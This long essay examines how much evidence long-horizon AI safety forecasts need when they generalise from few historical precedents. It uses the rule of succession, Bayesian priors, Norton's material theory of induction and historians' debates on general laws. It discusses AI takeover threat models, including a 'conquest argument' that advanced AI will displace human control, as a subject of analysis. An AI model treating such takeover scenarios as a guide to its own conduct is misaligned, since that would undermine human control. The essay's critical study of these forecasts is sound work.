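# How much evidence long-horizon AI safety forecasts need when they generalise from few events

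## What a forecast from few events claims, and how to write it down

Long-horizon AI safety forecasts are predictions, usually for dates ten or more years away, about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will stay under human control, cause a catastrophe or do little harm. People who forecast weather or elections can check their methods against thousands of past results. A transition to AI that outperforms people in all areas has never happened, so those who forecast it reason from a few events they consider similar, such as two economic revolutions, a few conquests, the spread of electricity and the decades since 1945 without a nuclear war. They can make a hasty generalisation, which means drawing a sweeping conclusion from too few cases, or commit slothful induction, which means dismissing a conclusion that the cases do support, usually by calling them a coincidence.

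A typical argument of this kind is that a weaker group loses control of its future when it meets a far more capable one, so advanced AI will probably displace human control by 2075. We will call this the conquest argument. It is simplified, but Kokotajlo (2020) made a related argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, treating three conquests by small Spanish and Portuguese forces as evidence about AI. He drew the far more modest conclusion that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, which makes a takeover by a small AI less implausible than people sometimes think. He also warned that one set of case studies proves nothing about AI.

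The conquest argument has four steps:

1. Past cases: some weaker societies lost control of their futures to more capable ones.
2. General claim: this is what happens when a far more capable group meets a weaker one.
3. Application: advanced AI and humanity will stand in that relation.
4. Date: it will happen by 2075.

Each step needs its own support, because evidence for one is rarely evidence for the next. Historians can confirm that an empire fell without learning anything about the empires that held out. Even a complete history of unequal encounters would not show whether AI, which people design and train, resembles a foreign army in the relevant respects. The year 2075 has to come from other evidence, such as trends in computing, because past conquests contain no information about it.

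Suppose a forecaster is 80 percent sure of each step, given the ones before it. The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent, which is already short of "probably". (Human control could also end by a route that the argument leaves out, so 41 percent is the chance that this argument goes through and not a forecast of the event.)

### The vocabulary

The claim about capable and weaker groups is a *generalisation*, meaning a claim about a whole class of cases that someone infers from some of them. A generalisation's *breadth* is how many cases it covers, how varied they are and how long a period they span. A forecast's *horizon* is the time between making it and the date it is about, so a forecast made at the end of 2026 about the end of 2075 has a horizon of 49 years.

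The *reference class* is the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the one ahead, such as every armed encounter between unequal societies since 1450. The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred in that class. If the weaker side lost control in eight of ten encounters (an invented figure), the base rate is 80 percent. The base rate is less informative if the class has high *heterogeneity*, meaning that its members differ in the respect that matters. For example, epidemics weakened some of the conquered societies but not others, and a case decided by disease is weak evidence about capability.

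Two cases are *independent* if, given the underlying rate, knowing the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of the other. Kokotajlo presumes that Pizarro, in Peru, learned from what Cortés had done in Mexico. If he did, their two successes are weaker evidence than two independent successes would be. A process is *stationary* if its underlying rates do not change over time, which is what anyone who applies a sixteenth-century rate to 2075 assumes.

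A *prior* is the probability that someone gives a claim before counting the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader gives the general claim a prior of 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4. The reader then learns of another conquest and judges it three times as probable if the claim is true. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. If the conquest were equally probable either way, the ratio would be one, and however vivid the story, the reader's probability should stay at 20 percent.

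A *mechanism* is the chain of causes by which a condition produces an outcome. In the conquest argument, greater capability might lead to better strategy, then to alliances with the weaker side's discontented factions, and then to control of that side's government. A *retrodiction* is a prediction about what still-unseen evidence of the past will show. For example, when Kokotajlo knew only about Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that similar events had happened elsewhere at around that time. He then went looking and found Afonso de Albuquerque's campaign in the Indian Ocean. This was a real but weak test, because someone who searches for successes will not come across many failed expeditions.

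### Wording that evidence can count against

The general claim in the conquest argument contains no "all", "most" or "some". Linguists call such sentences generics, and people are oddly lenient with them. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (2026) describes one explanation, the striking property hypothesis, which holds that people accept a generic more readily when the feature it describes is consequential, especially when it is harmful, because failing to avoid a danger is worse than avoiding something harmless. For example, people accept "Sharks bite swimmers" although very few sharks ever do. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with invented generics. Danger raised acceptance, but by less than earlier work had suggested. Claims about AI catastrophe describe a danger and so invite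 the same leniency, so a forecaster should state whether the claim covers all, most or some cases.

Describing the observed events in the past tense need not make a forecast less persuasive. In the experiments behind *Generics in science communication* (2026), participants thought generic conclusions applied more widely than past-tense ones but found the past-tense ones more credible.

The quantifier determines what the evidence must show. One counterexample disproves "always". "Usually" requires a count in which the weaker side loses in more than half of the cases. "Occasionally", Kokotajlo's word, requires only a few genuine instances, however many failures there are. It is therefore easy to support but gives little information about the odds in the next case.

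The claim needs a clear scope. "Far more capable" needs a test that someone can apply before the outcome is known, such as a comparison of weapons, ships and organisation. If a historian infers capability from victory, no outcome can count against the claim. Even a small qualification can change which cases the claim covers. Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption after readers pressed him on the role of disease, then removed the limit after reading three long histories. If the limit stays, the conquests are no evidence about an AI that arrives in a calm decade.

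The claim also needs a time limit. Without one, a society that has stayed independent beside a stronger neighbour for three hundred years is not a counterexample, because it might still lose its independence later.

A forecast also needs a precisely defined outcome, because loose wording can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between outcomes that sound similar. Forecasting platforms avoid this problem by setting concrete criteria that somebody can verify, but Sarma and colleagues point out that this tends to produce a narrower and easier target, and so probably an earlier date.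 A forecaster who writes "displace human control" has to choose between at least two meanings. It could mean that no human institution is able to shut down or overrule the AI systems that make most large decisions, or it could also include a world where people handed over those decisions willingly and could take them back.

Forecasters who expect gradual change face the same demand. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that a long causal chain separates new AI capabilities from their effects on society, and that people have many chances to intervene along it. They concede that many readers find this almost tautological. They decline to offer scenarios for 2035 or 2045, and they hold that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's view of the thesis. This makes the thesis hard to test. But they also predict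 that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and evidence could show either prediction to be wrong.

The conquest argument can be split into claims, some much broader than others. The claims below all use "usually" and a period of 25 years, so they differ only in what they cover.

| Version | Claim | What would count against it |
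|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Between 1450 and 1700, when a better-armed European seaborne expedition attacked a state, that state usually lost control of its own government within 25 years. | A full list of such attacks, failures included, in which half of the states or fewer lost control in that time. |
| Middle | Throughout recorded history, when a human society came into lasting contact with a far more capable one, it usually lost control of its own government within 25 years. | The same result from a list that covers all regions and eras, including contacts that began peacefully. |
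| Broad | When any group, human or artificial, becomes far more capable than another that it deals with, the weaker usually loses control of its own government within 25 years; so AI will more likely than not displace human control by the end of 2075. | The same result from a list that reaches beyond human societies; or human bodies that can still shut down or overrule the main AI systems 25 years after those systems became far more capable. |

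Writing the outcome down immediately weakens the argument. Afonso aimed to seize strategic ports, not whole empires, so his conquest, one of the three, may not fit even the narrow version.

Only the broad version covers AI. Forecasting AI from the narrow or the middle version requires a separate argument that AI belongs with expeditions and empires. The broad version already assumes this, which makes the assumption easier to overlook. With a period of 25 years, the 2075 date also depends on the unstated premise that far more capable AI will exist by about 2050, and the conquests provide no evidence about that.

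### Optimists and sceptics do it too

Forecasts of slow or harmless change often have the same four steps. The most common precedent is electricity, which economists class as a general-purpose technology. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) explains the idea with steam power, which mattered to the whole economy, whereas a better bread oven helps only bakers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades and offers the electrification of factories as the historical analogy. The four steps in his forecast are one past case, a general claim that such technologies spread slowly, the application to AI, and a rough date. Narayanan also lists causes of delay, such as learning curves, safety requirements and the need to change laws. These causes are a mechanism, and they give the forecast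 support that a single precedent could not.

Much of a forecast depends on which precedent the forecaster chooses, and even a single precedent can be read in different ways. Sarma and colleagues found both sides of the dispute citing electrification. Those who expect slow change note that electricity took decades to bring measurable gains. Those who expect fast change reply that such a lag is what one would expect early on from a technology that later proves transformative, and that AI is spreading faster than electricity did. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, thinks electrification is a good precedent but objects to relying on it so heavily. He would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which no radical new technology drove, and to the boom from information technology, which ended disappointingly early. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025),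 in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, consider the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope as alternative precedents. Inventions like the light bulb raise productivity growth only until the market is saturated, while those like the dynamo and the microscope have longer-lasting effects.

A base rate of false alarms can also be grounds for reassurance. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes that writing, the printing press, the telephone and the internet each provoked fears for the human mind, and treats that record as informative about present fears of AI. It also includes the counterargument that earlier tools stored or transmitted the products of thought, while AI agents can replace inference itself. Four alarms are a small reference class for a forecast in either direction.

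Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, classify these positions by whether they expect advanced AI to transform society, leaving aside whether it would be good or bad. "Transformationalists" think it will and "skeptics" doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak form, depending on how much uncertainty its members accept.

Strong transformationalists hold that the change is inevitable. Fisher and Severini put three people in this group: the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, and the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 was surer of the outcome than of how it would come about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a weak transformationalist, expects the change if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible, both of which he considers likely but not certain. Weak sceptics, such as the forecaster Theodore Modis, are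 just as willing to project across long spans of history but expect a different curve. Strong sceptics, among them the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limits his own analysis of AI to ten years, see little meaning in long-range forecasts.

Under this scheme, the word "probably" makes the conquest argument weakly transformationalist, and replacing it with "inevitably" would make it strongly so. A weak sceptic would dispute the date. A strong sceptic would refuse to discuss any date, on the grounds that nobody can say anything useful about 2075. That position is consistent, but it also rules out any assurance that people will still be in charge then.

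Fisher and Severini trace the split to three questions. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would people recognise it? How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict? Will innovation outrun the obstacles it meets, keep pace with them or fall behind? The last two are mostly about how to read history. For example, much of Kurzweil's data came from Modis, but Kurzweil sees an exponential curve in it, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve that will flatten. Inspecting computer chips would not settle their disagreement.

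Still, they go too far if they leave out the AI systems themselves. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on a popular podcast, also finds that the disagreement is mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals, but it counts differing ideas of intelligence and control among the sources. The two camps also describe a technical disagreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article from 2025. One side expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems automate AI research, while the other expects gradual, year-on-year improvement. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the first side's reply to its critics, identifies this self-improvement loop as the biggest disagreement and expects it within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that bottlenecks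 outside the AI systems would remain even then, though they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if the loop arrives. Evidence about the loop would bear heavily on the application and the date in the conquest argument, but would not change the support for its general claim about unequal groups.

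## Deciding whether a broader claim needs more evidence

A claim that covers more cases sometimes needs more evidence, but not always. Europeans who had seen thousands of white swans were still wrong to think all swans were white, because Australia has black ones. But chemists can establish a metal's melting point for every sample by measuring a few pieces. So someone who accepts the narrow version of the conquest argument on the evidence of only three conquests may not need more evidence to accept the broad one.

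### A standard that rises with breadth

The best argument for requiring more evidence is a short piece of mathematics from 1918. In *On the Relation Between Induction and Probability*, the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined someone drawing m counters from a bag of n, without putting any back, and finding that all m are white. He asked how probable it is that the whole bag is white. He assumed that the person starts with no idea of the proportion of white counters, and so treats every possible number of them, from none to n, as equally likely. There are n + 1 possible numbers, so before any counters are drawn, the probability that all are white is 1/(n + 1).

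Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, gives a quick way to get from there to the answer. If every number of whites in the whole bag is equally likely, then every number of whites among the first m draws is equally likely too, and the chance that all m come out white is 1/(m + 1). A bag that is all white is certain to produce m white draws. So the probability of an all-white bag, given the draws, is the first chance divided by the second:

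1/(n + 1) ÷ 1/(m + 1) = (m + 1)/(n + 1)

In the conquest argument, a white counter is an encounter in which the weaker side lost control. Suppose that all three known cases fit this pattern. If the claim covers one more case, the probability that every case fits is 4/5, or 80 percent. If it covers ten more, the probability is 4/14, or 29 percent, and if it covers a hundred more, it is 4/104, or about 4 percent. By this calculation, a claim becomes more probable than not only once about half the cases it covers have been checked. A claim that is ten times as broad needs about ten times as many known cases to be equally probable.

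The same assumptions give a much higher probability that the next case alone will conform. After m white draws, the next counter is white with probability (m + 1)/(m + 2). This is the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had found in the eighteenth century for an endless series of trials. The probability does not depend on the size of the bag, so three conforming cases make the next one 80 percent probable whether the class has four members or four million. The arrival of advanced AI is a single case, so a forecaster could try to reason directly from the conquests to AI, without relying on the general law.

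Broad noticed that both formulas assume a fair selection, in which every counter had the same chance of being drawn. Past cases are never a fair selection of past and future ones, because nobody can observe an event that has not happened yet. Broad compared this to drawing from a bag with a rigid partition that the hand cannot get past, and he proved that the partition can only lower the probability of a general law. Suppose the three conquests are all the cases on the near side and ten future cases lie beyond it. The probability that all thirteen conform is then at most 1/11, or 9 percent, compared with 29 percent without the partition.

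He got this by assuming that the near side gives no information about the far side, which is too strict for crows and for most of physics. Later writers replaced this assumption with a judgment that cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. As Zabell explains, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that anyone who judges past and future cases exchangeable must, to be consistent, expect future frequencies to resemble past ones. This is a respectable answer to Broad, but it depends on judging the cases exchangeable in the first place. A forecaster who treats Pizarro's attack on the Incas and the arrival of advanced AI as exchangeable has already assumed the hardest step of the conquest argument.

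### Giving an exact law a real chance

Broad's formula gives absurd results even when the cases are extremely alike. Zabell calculates that if the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, the formula gives only a 56 percent probability that it will rise every day for the next 4,000 years.

The problem is the even prior, which gives "all 103 cases conform" the same probability as "41 of the 103 conform", under 1 percent. Anyone who adopts this prior therefore assumes from the start that an exact law is very unlikely, even though the prior looks neutral. For an infinite class, the law's prior probability is zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. Zabell points out that this amounts to certainty that the law is false, which is far from having no opinion.

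The following year, the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys replied to Broad in *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability*, objecting that people hardly ever have grounds for the even prior. Similar things tend to turn up together, so a bag is more likely to be all white, or to have no white in it, than to hold any particular mixture. They also argued that a large sample of black crows is enough to support the claim that nearly all crows are black, with a margin of error that depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of crows in the world. (This is why a poll of a thousand voters works about as well in a big country as in a small one.) But they agreed with Broad that experience alone is too little to support a law with no exceptions, and that "some further datum is required".

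One way to assess an exact law is to give it a separate share of prior probability. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, credit Haldane, a biologist, with the first concrete rule of this kind, in 1932. In the simplest version, the exact law starts with a probability of 1/2, and the other half is spread evenly over all the proportions that might hold if the law is false.

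Three conforming cases are certain if the law is true and have a 1/4 chance if it is false, by the same reasoning as before. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which turns even odds into 4:1, or a probability of 80 percent. If the law starts at 5 percent instead, its odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17 percent. The number of cases the law covers doesn't affect either result.

The table gives the probability, after three conforming cases, that all the further cases conform too.

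| Further cases covered | Even prior | Exact law starts at 50% | Exact law starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 96% | 83% |
| 10 | 29% | 86% | 41% |
| 100 | 4% | 81% | 21% |
| No limit | 0% | 80% | 17% |

With the even prior, a claim becomes much less probable as it covers more cases. If the law instead starts at 50 percent, covering more cases lowers the claim's probability only slightly, because most of the probability is on the law being true, and the law would hold in any number of cases.

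A broader claim needs more evidence only if broadening it lowers its prior probability. If the prior falls from 50 percent to 5 percent, for example, reaching 80 percent takes 75 conforming cases instead of three. A forecaster therefore has to work out how far the prior drops, and why.

Broadening a claim need not make it much less probable. Broad noted that a hypothesis made of more separate propositions tends to be less probable, but only as a tendency. Three independent propositions that are each 90 percent probable are jointly more probable (73 percent) than two at 80 percent (64 percent). A narrow claim can also need extra explanation. "Better-armed expeditions won between 1450 and 1700" needs an account of what was special about those years, and if nothing was, the dates don't make the claim any safer.

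The cases themselves also cannot supply the prior. Keynes (1920), in *Pure Induction*, argued that repeated instances strengthen a generalisation only if it already has some probability from another source, and only if the instances are distinct enough that nobody could infer one from another. He thought this source was usually analogy. He held that most scientific predictions depend less on the number of past cases than on how closely their circumstances resemble those of the case being predicted.

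De Morgan, the logician who promoted Laplace's work in England, held that no finite experience gives any probability to the claim that the future will match the past for all time. Zabell calls this response "stonewalling". It partly resembles the strong sceptics' refusal to discuss any date for advanced AI, and it has a similar drawback, because it applies to every law. Someone who rejects the melting point of bismuth because the universe contains a great deal of untested bismuth is committing slothful induction.

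### Less probable does not mean much harder to support

People often cite a theorem against broad claims. If a broad claim entails a narrow one, the broad claim cannot be more probable than the narrow one, because the narrow claim is true whenever the broad one is. For example, "all bismuth melts at 271°C" cannot be more probable than "all the bismuth in Pittsburgh melts at 271°C".

The claim about all bismuth does not necessarily need much more evidence than the claim about the bismuth in Pittsburgh. The gap between their probabilities is the chance that the bismuth in Pittsburgh conforms and some bismuth elsewhere does not, which chemists would consider negligible. The gap between "all European swans are white" and "all swans are white" was substantial, because a bird population on another continent can easily differ in colour. The same theorem applies to both cases, but they differ in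 how easily the narrow claim could be true while the broad one is false.

The theorem does not apply to the three versions of the conquest argument as written, because they contain the word "usually". A majority in a large class does not guarantee a majority in each part of it. The weaker side could have lost most encounters throughout history but held out against most European seaborne attacks between 1450 and 1700, which would make the middle version true and the narrow one false.

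Broad's formula is about claims with no exceptions, so it is also much less of an obstacle to a claim that says "usually". Under the even prior, three fair draws from a very large class, all conforming, leave the probability that every member conforms at practically zero. But they make it 94 percent probable that more than half of the class conforms, and 34 percent probable that more than nine-tenths does. Weakening "always" to "usually" therefore raises a claim's probability far more than narrowing the class does. The 94 percent figure doesn't carry over to Kokotajlo's conquests, which are far from fair draws because he went looking for successes.

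Schiller, in *Genericity and Inductive Inference*, goes further, arguing that conforming instances support generic claims, such as "ravens are black", rather than claims about all ravens. This view fits how people reason and avoids Broad's problem. But generic claims serve forecasters poorly, because they state no threshold and so no number of exceptions would refute them.

### Popper's case for improbable claims

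The philosopher Karl Popper drew a different conclusion from the theorem. A claim that covers more also rules out more, so it is less probable and easier to refute, and Popper thought science should look for such claims. For example, a prediction that the world of 2075 will differ from today's is almost certain to be right, but it is uninformative. Popper called a bold theory that survives severe tests "well corroborated", and he insisted that this is not the same as being probable.

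The philosopher of science John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, sides with critics who think Popper's account does not resemble real science unless better corroboration also justifies stronger belief. Anyone who has to act on a forecast will find this criticism hard to dismiss. A government cannot base its AI policy on a claim whose main merit is that it would be interesting if true. Popper's advice about which claims to write down and test is good, and it supports testing the broad version of the conquest argument, but it gives no reason to believe that version.

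The probability calculus supports one part of Popper's view, and Broad had already worked that part out. When a hypothesis implies something that turns out to be true, the hypothesis gains more probability if that outcome was otherwise improbable. Suppose a broad claim starts at 5 percent. If it implies something that had an even chance of happening anyway, success raises it to about 10 percent. If it implies something that otherwise had a 10 percent chance, success raises it to 34 percent. Bold claims can therefore gain probability quickly, but only when they make predictions that their rivals do not. One more conquest that every historian would have expected adds little support for the broad claim, however dramatic the story is.

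### Bismuth, wax and Mill's puzzle

How much evidence a broader claim needs therefore depends heavily on the prior. John Stuart Mill noticed the same difficulty in the nineteenth century, without the mathematics. He observed that a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general claim, while in other cases thousands barely help. He thought that whoever could explain why would have solved the problem of induction.

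Norton compares two inferences of identical form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. The inference about bismuth is so secure that textbooks print the figure after a few measurements, while the one about wax is very weak. In *A Survey of Inductive Generalization* (2002), Norton concludes that the rule "some are, so all are" is not enough to tell us how strong an inference is.

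Norton argues that the strength comes from facts about the subject. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have similar physical properties. "Wax" covers various mixtures of hydrocarbons, and there is no reason to expect them to melt at the same temperature. Norton's *material theory of induction* builds on this, holding that there are no universal rules of inductive inference and that every good induction depends on facts that hold in its own domain. But sulphur, also an element, comes in several forms with different melting points, and a chemist has to know that before generalising from one lump.

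The facts also determine which property a forecaster can safely generalise. The chapter *The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated* describes how Marie Curie processed tons of ore to get a few tenths of a gram of radium. From this small sample she reported the crystal form of radium chloride in general, and ten years later the physicist Ernest Rutherford repeated it as settled fact. They could generalise from so little because crystallographers had spent generations finding the right way to classify crystals. Outward shape would not have worked, because common salt usually forms cubes but can form octahedra in the presence of urea, even though both shapes belong to the same crystal system.

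Crystallography can justify generalising from one crystal to others of its kind, but we have no comparable theory for empires. When the Aztec state fell, it lost its capital, its rulers and its independence, and nobody has established which of these losses, if any, a society can expect whenever it meets a more capable one. "Lost control of its own government within 25 years" is a good outcome to count because it is clear, but that doesn't show that it will generalise to other cases.

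In the second part of *The Relation Between Induction and Probability*, Broad observed that people trust inductions about crows, swans or pieces of silver but not about the colour of billiard balls. Crows form a natural kind. A bird has to resemble known crows in many ways before anyone calls it a crow, so an induction about crows always rests on a strong analogy. An induction about "groups that meet a far more capable group" has very little analogy to rest on. The Inca empire and the humanity of 2060 would both belong to that class because of one shared relation, and they could differ in almost everything else.

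### Heterogeneity in numbers

Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities and update them on evidence, as in the calculations above. They can express the difference between bismuth and wax as a difference in priors. Beta distributions are a convenient family of priors for an unknown proportion. A forecaster who starts with Beta(*a*, *b*) reasons as if they had already seen *a* conforming cases and *b* exceptions, though *a* and *b* need not be whole numbers. The even prior is Beta(1, 1).

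Suppose two forecasters both give the first case a 50 percent chance of conforming. One uses Beta(0.1, 0.1), which has most of its weight close to 0 and 1. This forecaster expects nearly all cases in the class to conform or nearly all not to, but does not know which. The other uses Beta(5, 5), which has most of its weight around one half, and so expects a mixture. If both parameters equal a, the probability that the next case conforms after one conforming case is (1 + a)/(1 + 2a). For Beta(0.1, 0.1) that is 1.1/1.2, or 92 percent. For Beta(5, 5) it is 6/11, or 55 percent. The forecaster who expects a mixture would need to see fifty conforming cases in a row to become as confident as the other is after one.

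This is a small version of Mill's puzzle, and it shows why heterogeneity matters more than the number of cases. But the forecaster still has to get the 0.1 or the 5 from somewhere. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) showed that people could learn this value from other classes. The paper's model is first trained on twenty bags of marbles, ten all white and ten all black. Given one black marble from a new bag, it then predicts that nearly the whole bag is black. If the earlier bags held mixtures, one marble changes its prediction much less.

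People reason in much the same way. Kemp and colleagues drew on a 1983 experiment in which participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. The participants concluded that most of the tribe was brown-skinned, but they gave a much lower estimate for obesity. Many explained that members of a tribe are alike in skin colour but vary in weight. After training on twenty members from each of twenty tribes, the model's estimates showed the same difference. For skin colour, one person from a new tribe was almost as informative as twenty.

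A forecaster could do something similar with history, treating each region and period as a bag. One or two cases from a new setting would be strong evidence about the rest of it if encounters between unequal societies nearly always ended the same way within each setting, but not if outcomes varied within every setting. But even when every earlier bag was uniform, the model needed one marble from a new bag to predict the colour of the rest. The conquests are draws from other bags, and we have no draw from the bag for far more capable AI because no such AI has yet dealt with humanity.

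### What Bayesians say against Norton

Norton thinks that examples like these support his view that background facts justify an inductive inference and the formula only makes it look more general than it is. How far one white swan supports "all swans are white" depends on how probable a white swan would be if the claim were false, which depends on a prior that somebody chose before seeing any evidence. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), Norton grants that probabilistic methods work very well where background facts warrant them, but rejects the idea that they apply everywhere by default. He had supported this in *There are no universal rules for induction* (2010) with indeterministic physical systems that come with no probabilities, which he argued Bayesians cannot responsibly analyse.

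A Bayesian would naturally reply that facts about elements and mixtures belong in the prior, so one rule handles both bismuth and wax with different inputs. The work of Kemp and colleagues strengthens this reply, because in their model even the expectation of uniformity is learned from data by the same general rule. *For Universal Rules, Against Induction* (2022), a response to Norton's 2010 paper, raises the related objection that Norton's local inductions, if they are any good, have to involve general principles, which then need support of their own. "Samples of an element are generally alike" is itself a generalisation, much broader than the claim about bismuth. The essay also disputes Norton's case against Bayesians who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief.

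The objection about general principles looks right. Local facts do not remove the need for broad claims, and the best-supported inductions often rest on very broad ones. But Norton's caution still applies to AI forecasts, because nobody has measured how uniform the outcomes are in a class that includes both empires and AI systems. A forecaster who chooses Beta(0.1, 0.1) for that class is making an assumption about uniformity, and the precise parameters do not make it better supported. It is sensible to run the forecast with both priors. If the result changes from 92 percent to 55 percent, the forecast depends mainly on an assumption of uniformity, and that assumption needs evidence more urgently than the count does.

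### Testing the three versions

A broader claim needs hardly any more evidence than a narrower one if nothing could plausibly make the narrower claim true and the broader one false. If something could, the forecaster needs evidence about that particular thing, and more cases of the kind they already have will not provide it.

Even the narrow version of the claim, about European seaborne attacks between 1450 and 1700, has to generalise from a few famous conquests to all the attacks on its list. These attacks were similar in weapons, ships and period, which makes generalising easier. But they differed in whether an epidemic struck the defenders and in whether the attackers wanted an empire or, like Afonso, a string of ports. The class is therefore closer to wax, whose melting point varies between samples, than to bismuth, so a few famous successes cannot stand in for the full list.

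The middle version of the claim, about all human societies, adds thousands of years and every continent to the narrow one. The narrow claim could be true and the middle one false if the Europeans won because of something peculiar to them, such as gunpowder, ocean-going ships or the diseases they carried, or if peaceful contact usually leaves the weaker side in charge of its own affairs. Twenty more seaborne conquests would share all of those features, so they wouldn't rule out any of these explanations. A few encounters without guns, without new diseases or without an initial attack would be more useful, provided that whoever chose them didn't know how they ended. There is a separate dispute about whether historical case studies can support a claim this broad at all.

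The broad version adds only one new kind of case, AI systems, but the forecast is about that case. The middle version could be true and the AI forecast still false, because people design and train AI systems, can test them before relying on them, and may be able to switch them off. None of this was true of empires and their conquerors, or of any other human encounter, so studying more human encounters cannot show whether these differences matter. Evidence on that has to come from AI systems, or from a mechanism that would operate in both settings.

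An example with invented figures shows where the effort should go. Suppose a reader gives the narrow version a 70 percent chance of being true. If it is true, the reader sees a 70 percent chance that the pattern extends to human societies generally, and if it does, a 40 percent chance that it also extends to AI. The chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 20 percent. Extensive archival research that raised the first figure to 95 percent would bring the total to about 27 percent, while evidence about AI that raised the last figure to 80 percent would bring it to about 39 percent.

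Reassuring forecasts have to pass the same test. Electrification took decades, and some forecasts assume AI will too. But AI doesn't require factories to be rewired, so it could spread faster. The causes of delay that Narayanan lists could still slow AI as they slowed electricity. If they do, this one well-understood precedent gives the forecast considerable support. If they don't, adding steam power and the telephone as precedents won't make the forecast sound. Similarly, a long run of years without a disaster won't justify a forecast of continued safety if whatever kept those years safe changes.

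## When historical cases can support a general claim: the debate among historians and philosophers of science

Historians and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether a few past episodes can support a general claim. The dispute bears directly on the second step of the conquest argument, which is a general claim about unequal groups.

### Does explaining one conquest assume a law?

In 1942 the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that history relies on general laws just as physics does. He held that to explain an event is to deduce it from earlier conditions and general laws, both of which need good evidence. As Little (2012) recounts in *Hempel after 70 years*, Hempel knew that historians rarely write like this, and called their usual accounts "explanation sketches", with the laws still to be filled in. For example, a historian might write that farmers left the Dust Bowl for California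 because of drought and sandstorms. In Hempel's view this relies on a law such as "populations tend to move to places with better living conditions".

If Hempel was right, anyone who explains the fall of the Inca state by superior Spanish weapons accepts a law about better-armed attackers. This doesn't help the conquest argument, because Hempel required separate evidence for the law. The explanation depends on the law, so it cannot also be evidence for it.

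The philosopher William Dray doubted that anyone could state these laws. In *The Doctrine of Implicit Law* (1957), he imagined a logician questioning a historian who has written that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies harmed French interests. The logician proposes the law that rulers who harm their subjects' interests become unpopular. The historian rejects it because Louis was unpopular for particular policies, namely foreign wars, the persecution of religious minorities and the upkeep of a parasitic court. The logician adds these to the law. The historian replies that people also blamed the king personally and that he did not placate them with bread and circuses, so the logician adds that too. Eventually the historian has no reasonable objection left, but by then the law may apply only to Louis.

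The logician could instead make the law so vague that hardly anything would count against it, or weaken it with "usually". Dray thought a law containing "usually" could not explain why this particular king became unpopular, because it would have been just as compatible with his staying popular.

Accounts of the fall of the Incas follow the same pattern. Pizarro had steel weapons and horses, but he also arrived at the end of a civil war, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and Pizarro captured the new one at their first meeting. Each detail improves the explanation, but a law that includes it applies to fewer cases.

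Dray's objection is a bigger problem for Hempel than for forecasters, who don't have to explain the events they predict. An insurer can set premiums from accident rates without knowing why any particular driver crashed. Similarly, if the weaker side lost most of the encounters on a fair list, that would support a forecast about the next encounter without explaining any of the earlier ones.

Little agrees that the laws Hempel needed do not exist. He examines generalisations about individuals, groups, organisations and wars, such as the claim that revolutions don't happen when people are satisfied, and finds exceptions to all of them. He would prefer historians to trace the mechanisms at work in each case. But a generalisation with exceptions can still be useful to a forecaster who knows roughly how common the exceptions are, though Little doesn't give that information for any of his examples.

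### A history that has happened only once

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that there can be no law of the development of human society as a whole. Society has developed only once, so any account of its development describes a single process, however many centuries it covers. One process can suggest a law, but testing the law requires other cases. Popper compared this to watching one caterpillar grow. Someone watching it might notice a trend, but trends can stop, and however carefully they watched, they could not predict that it would turn into a butterfly.

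In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (1959), a review of Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse complained that he often could not tell who had ever held the theories Popper was attacking. But Popper's argument applies to anyone who reasons from the course of history as a whole. Some forecasters treat the farming and industrial revolutions as the first two stages of a sequence and AI as the third. That sequence has happened only once, so they have no other case in which to check whether a third stage follows.

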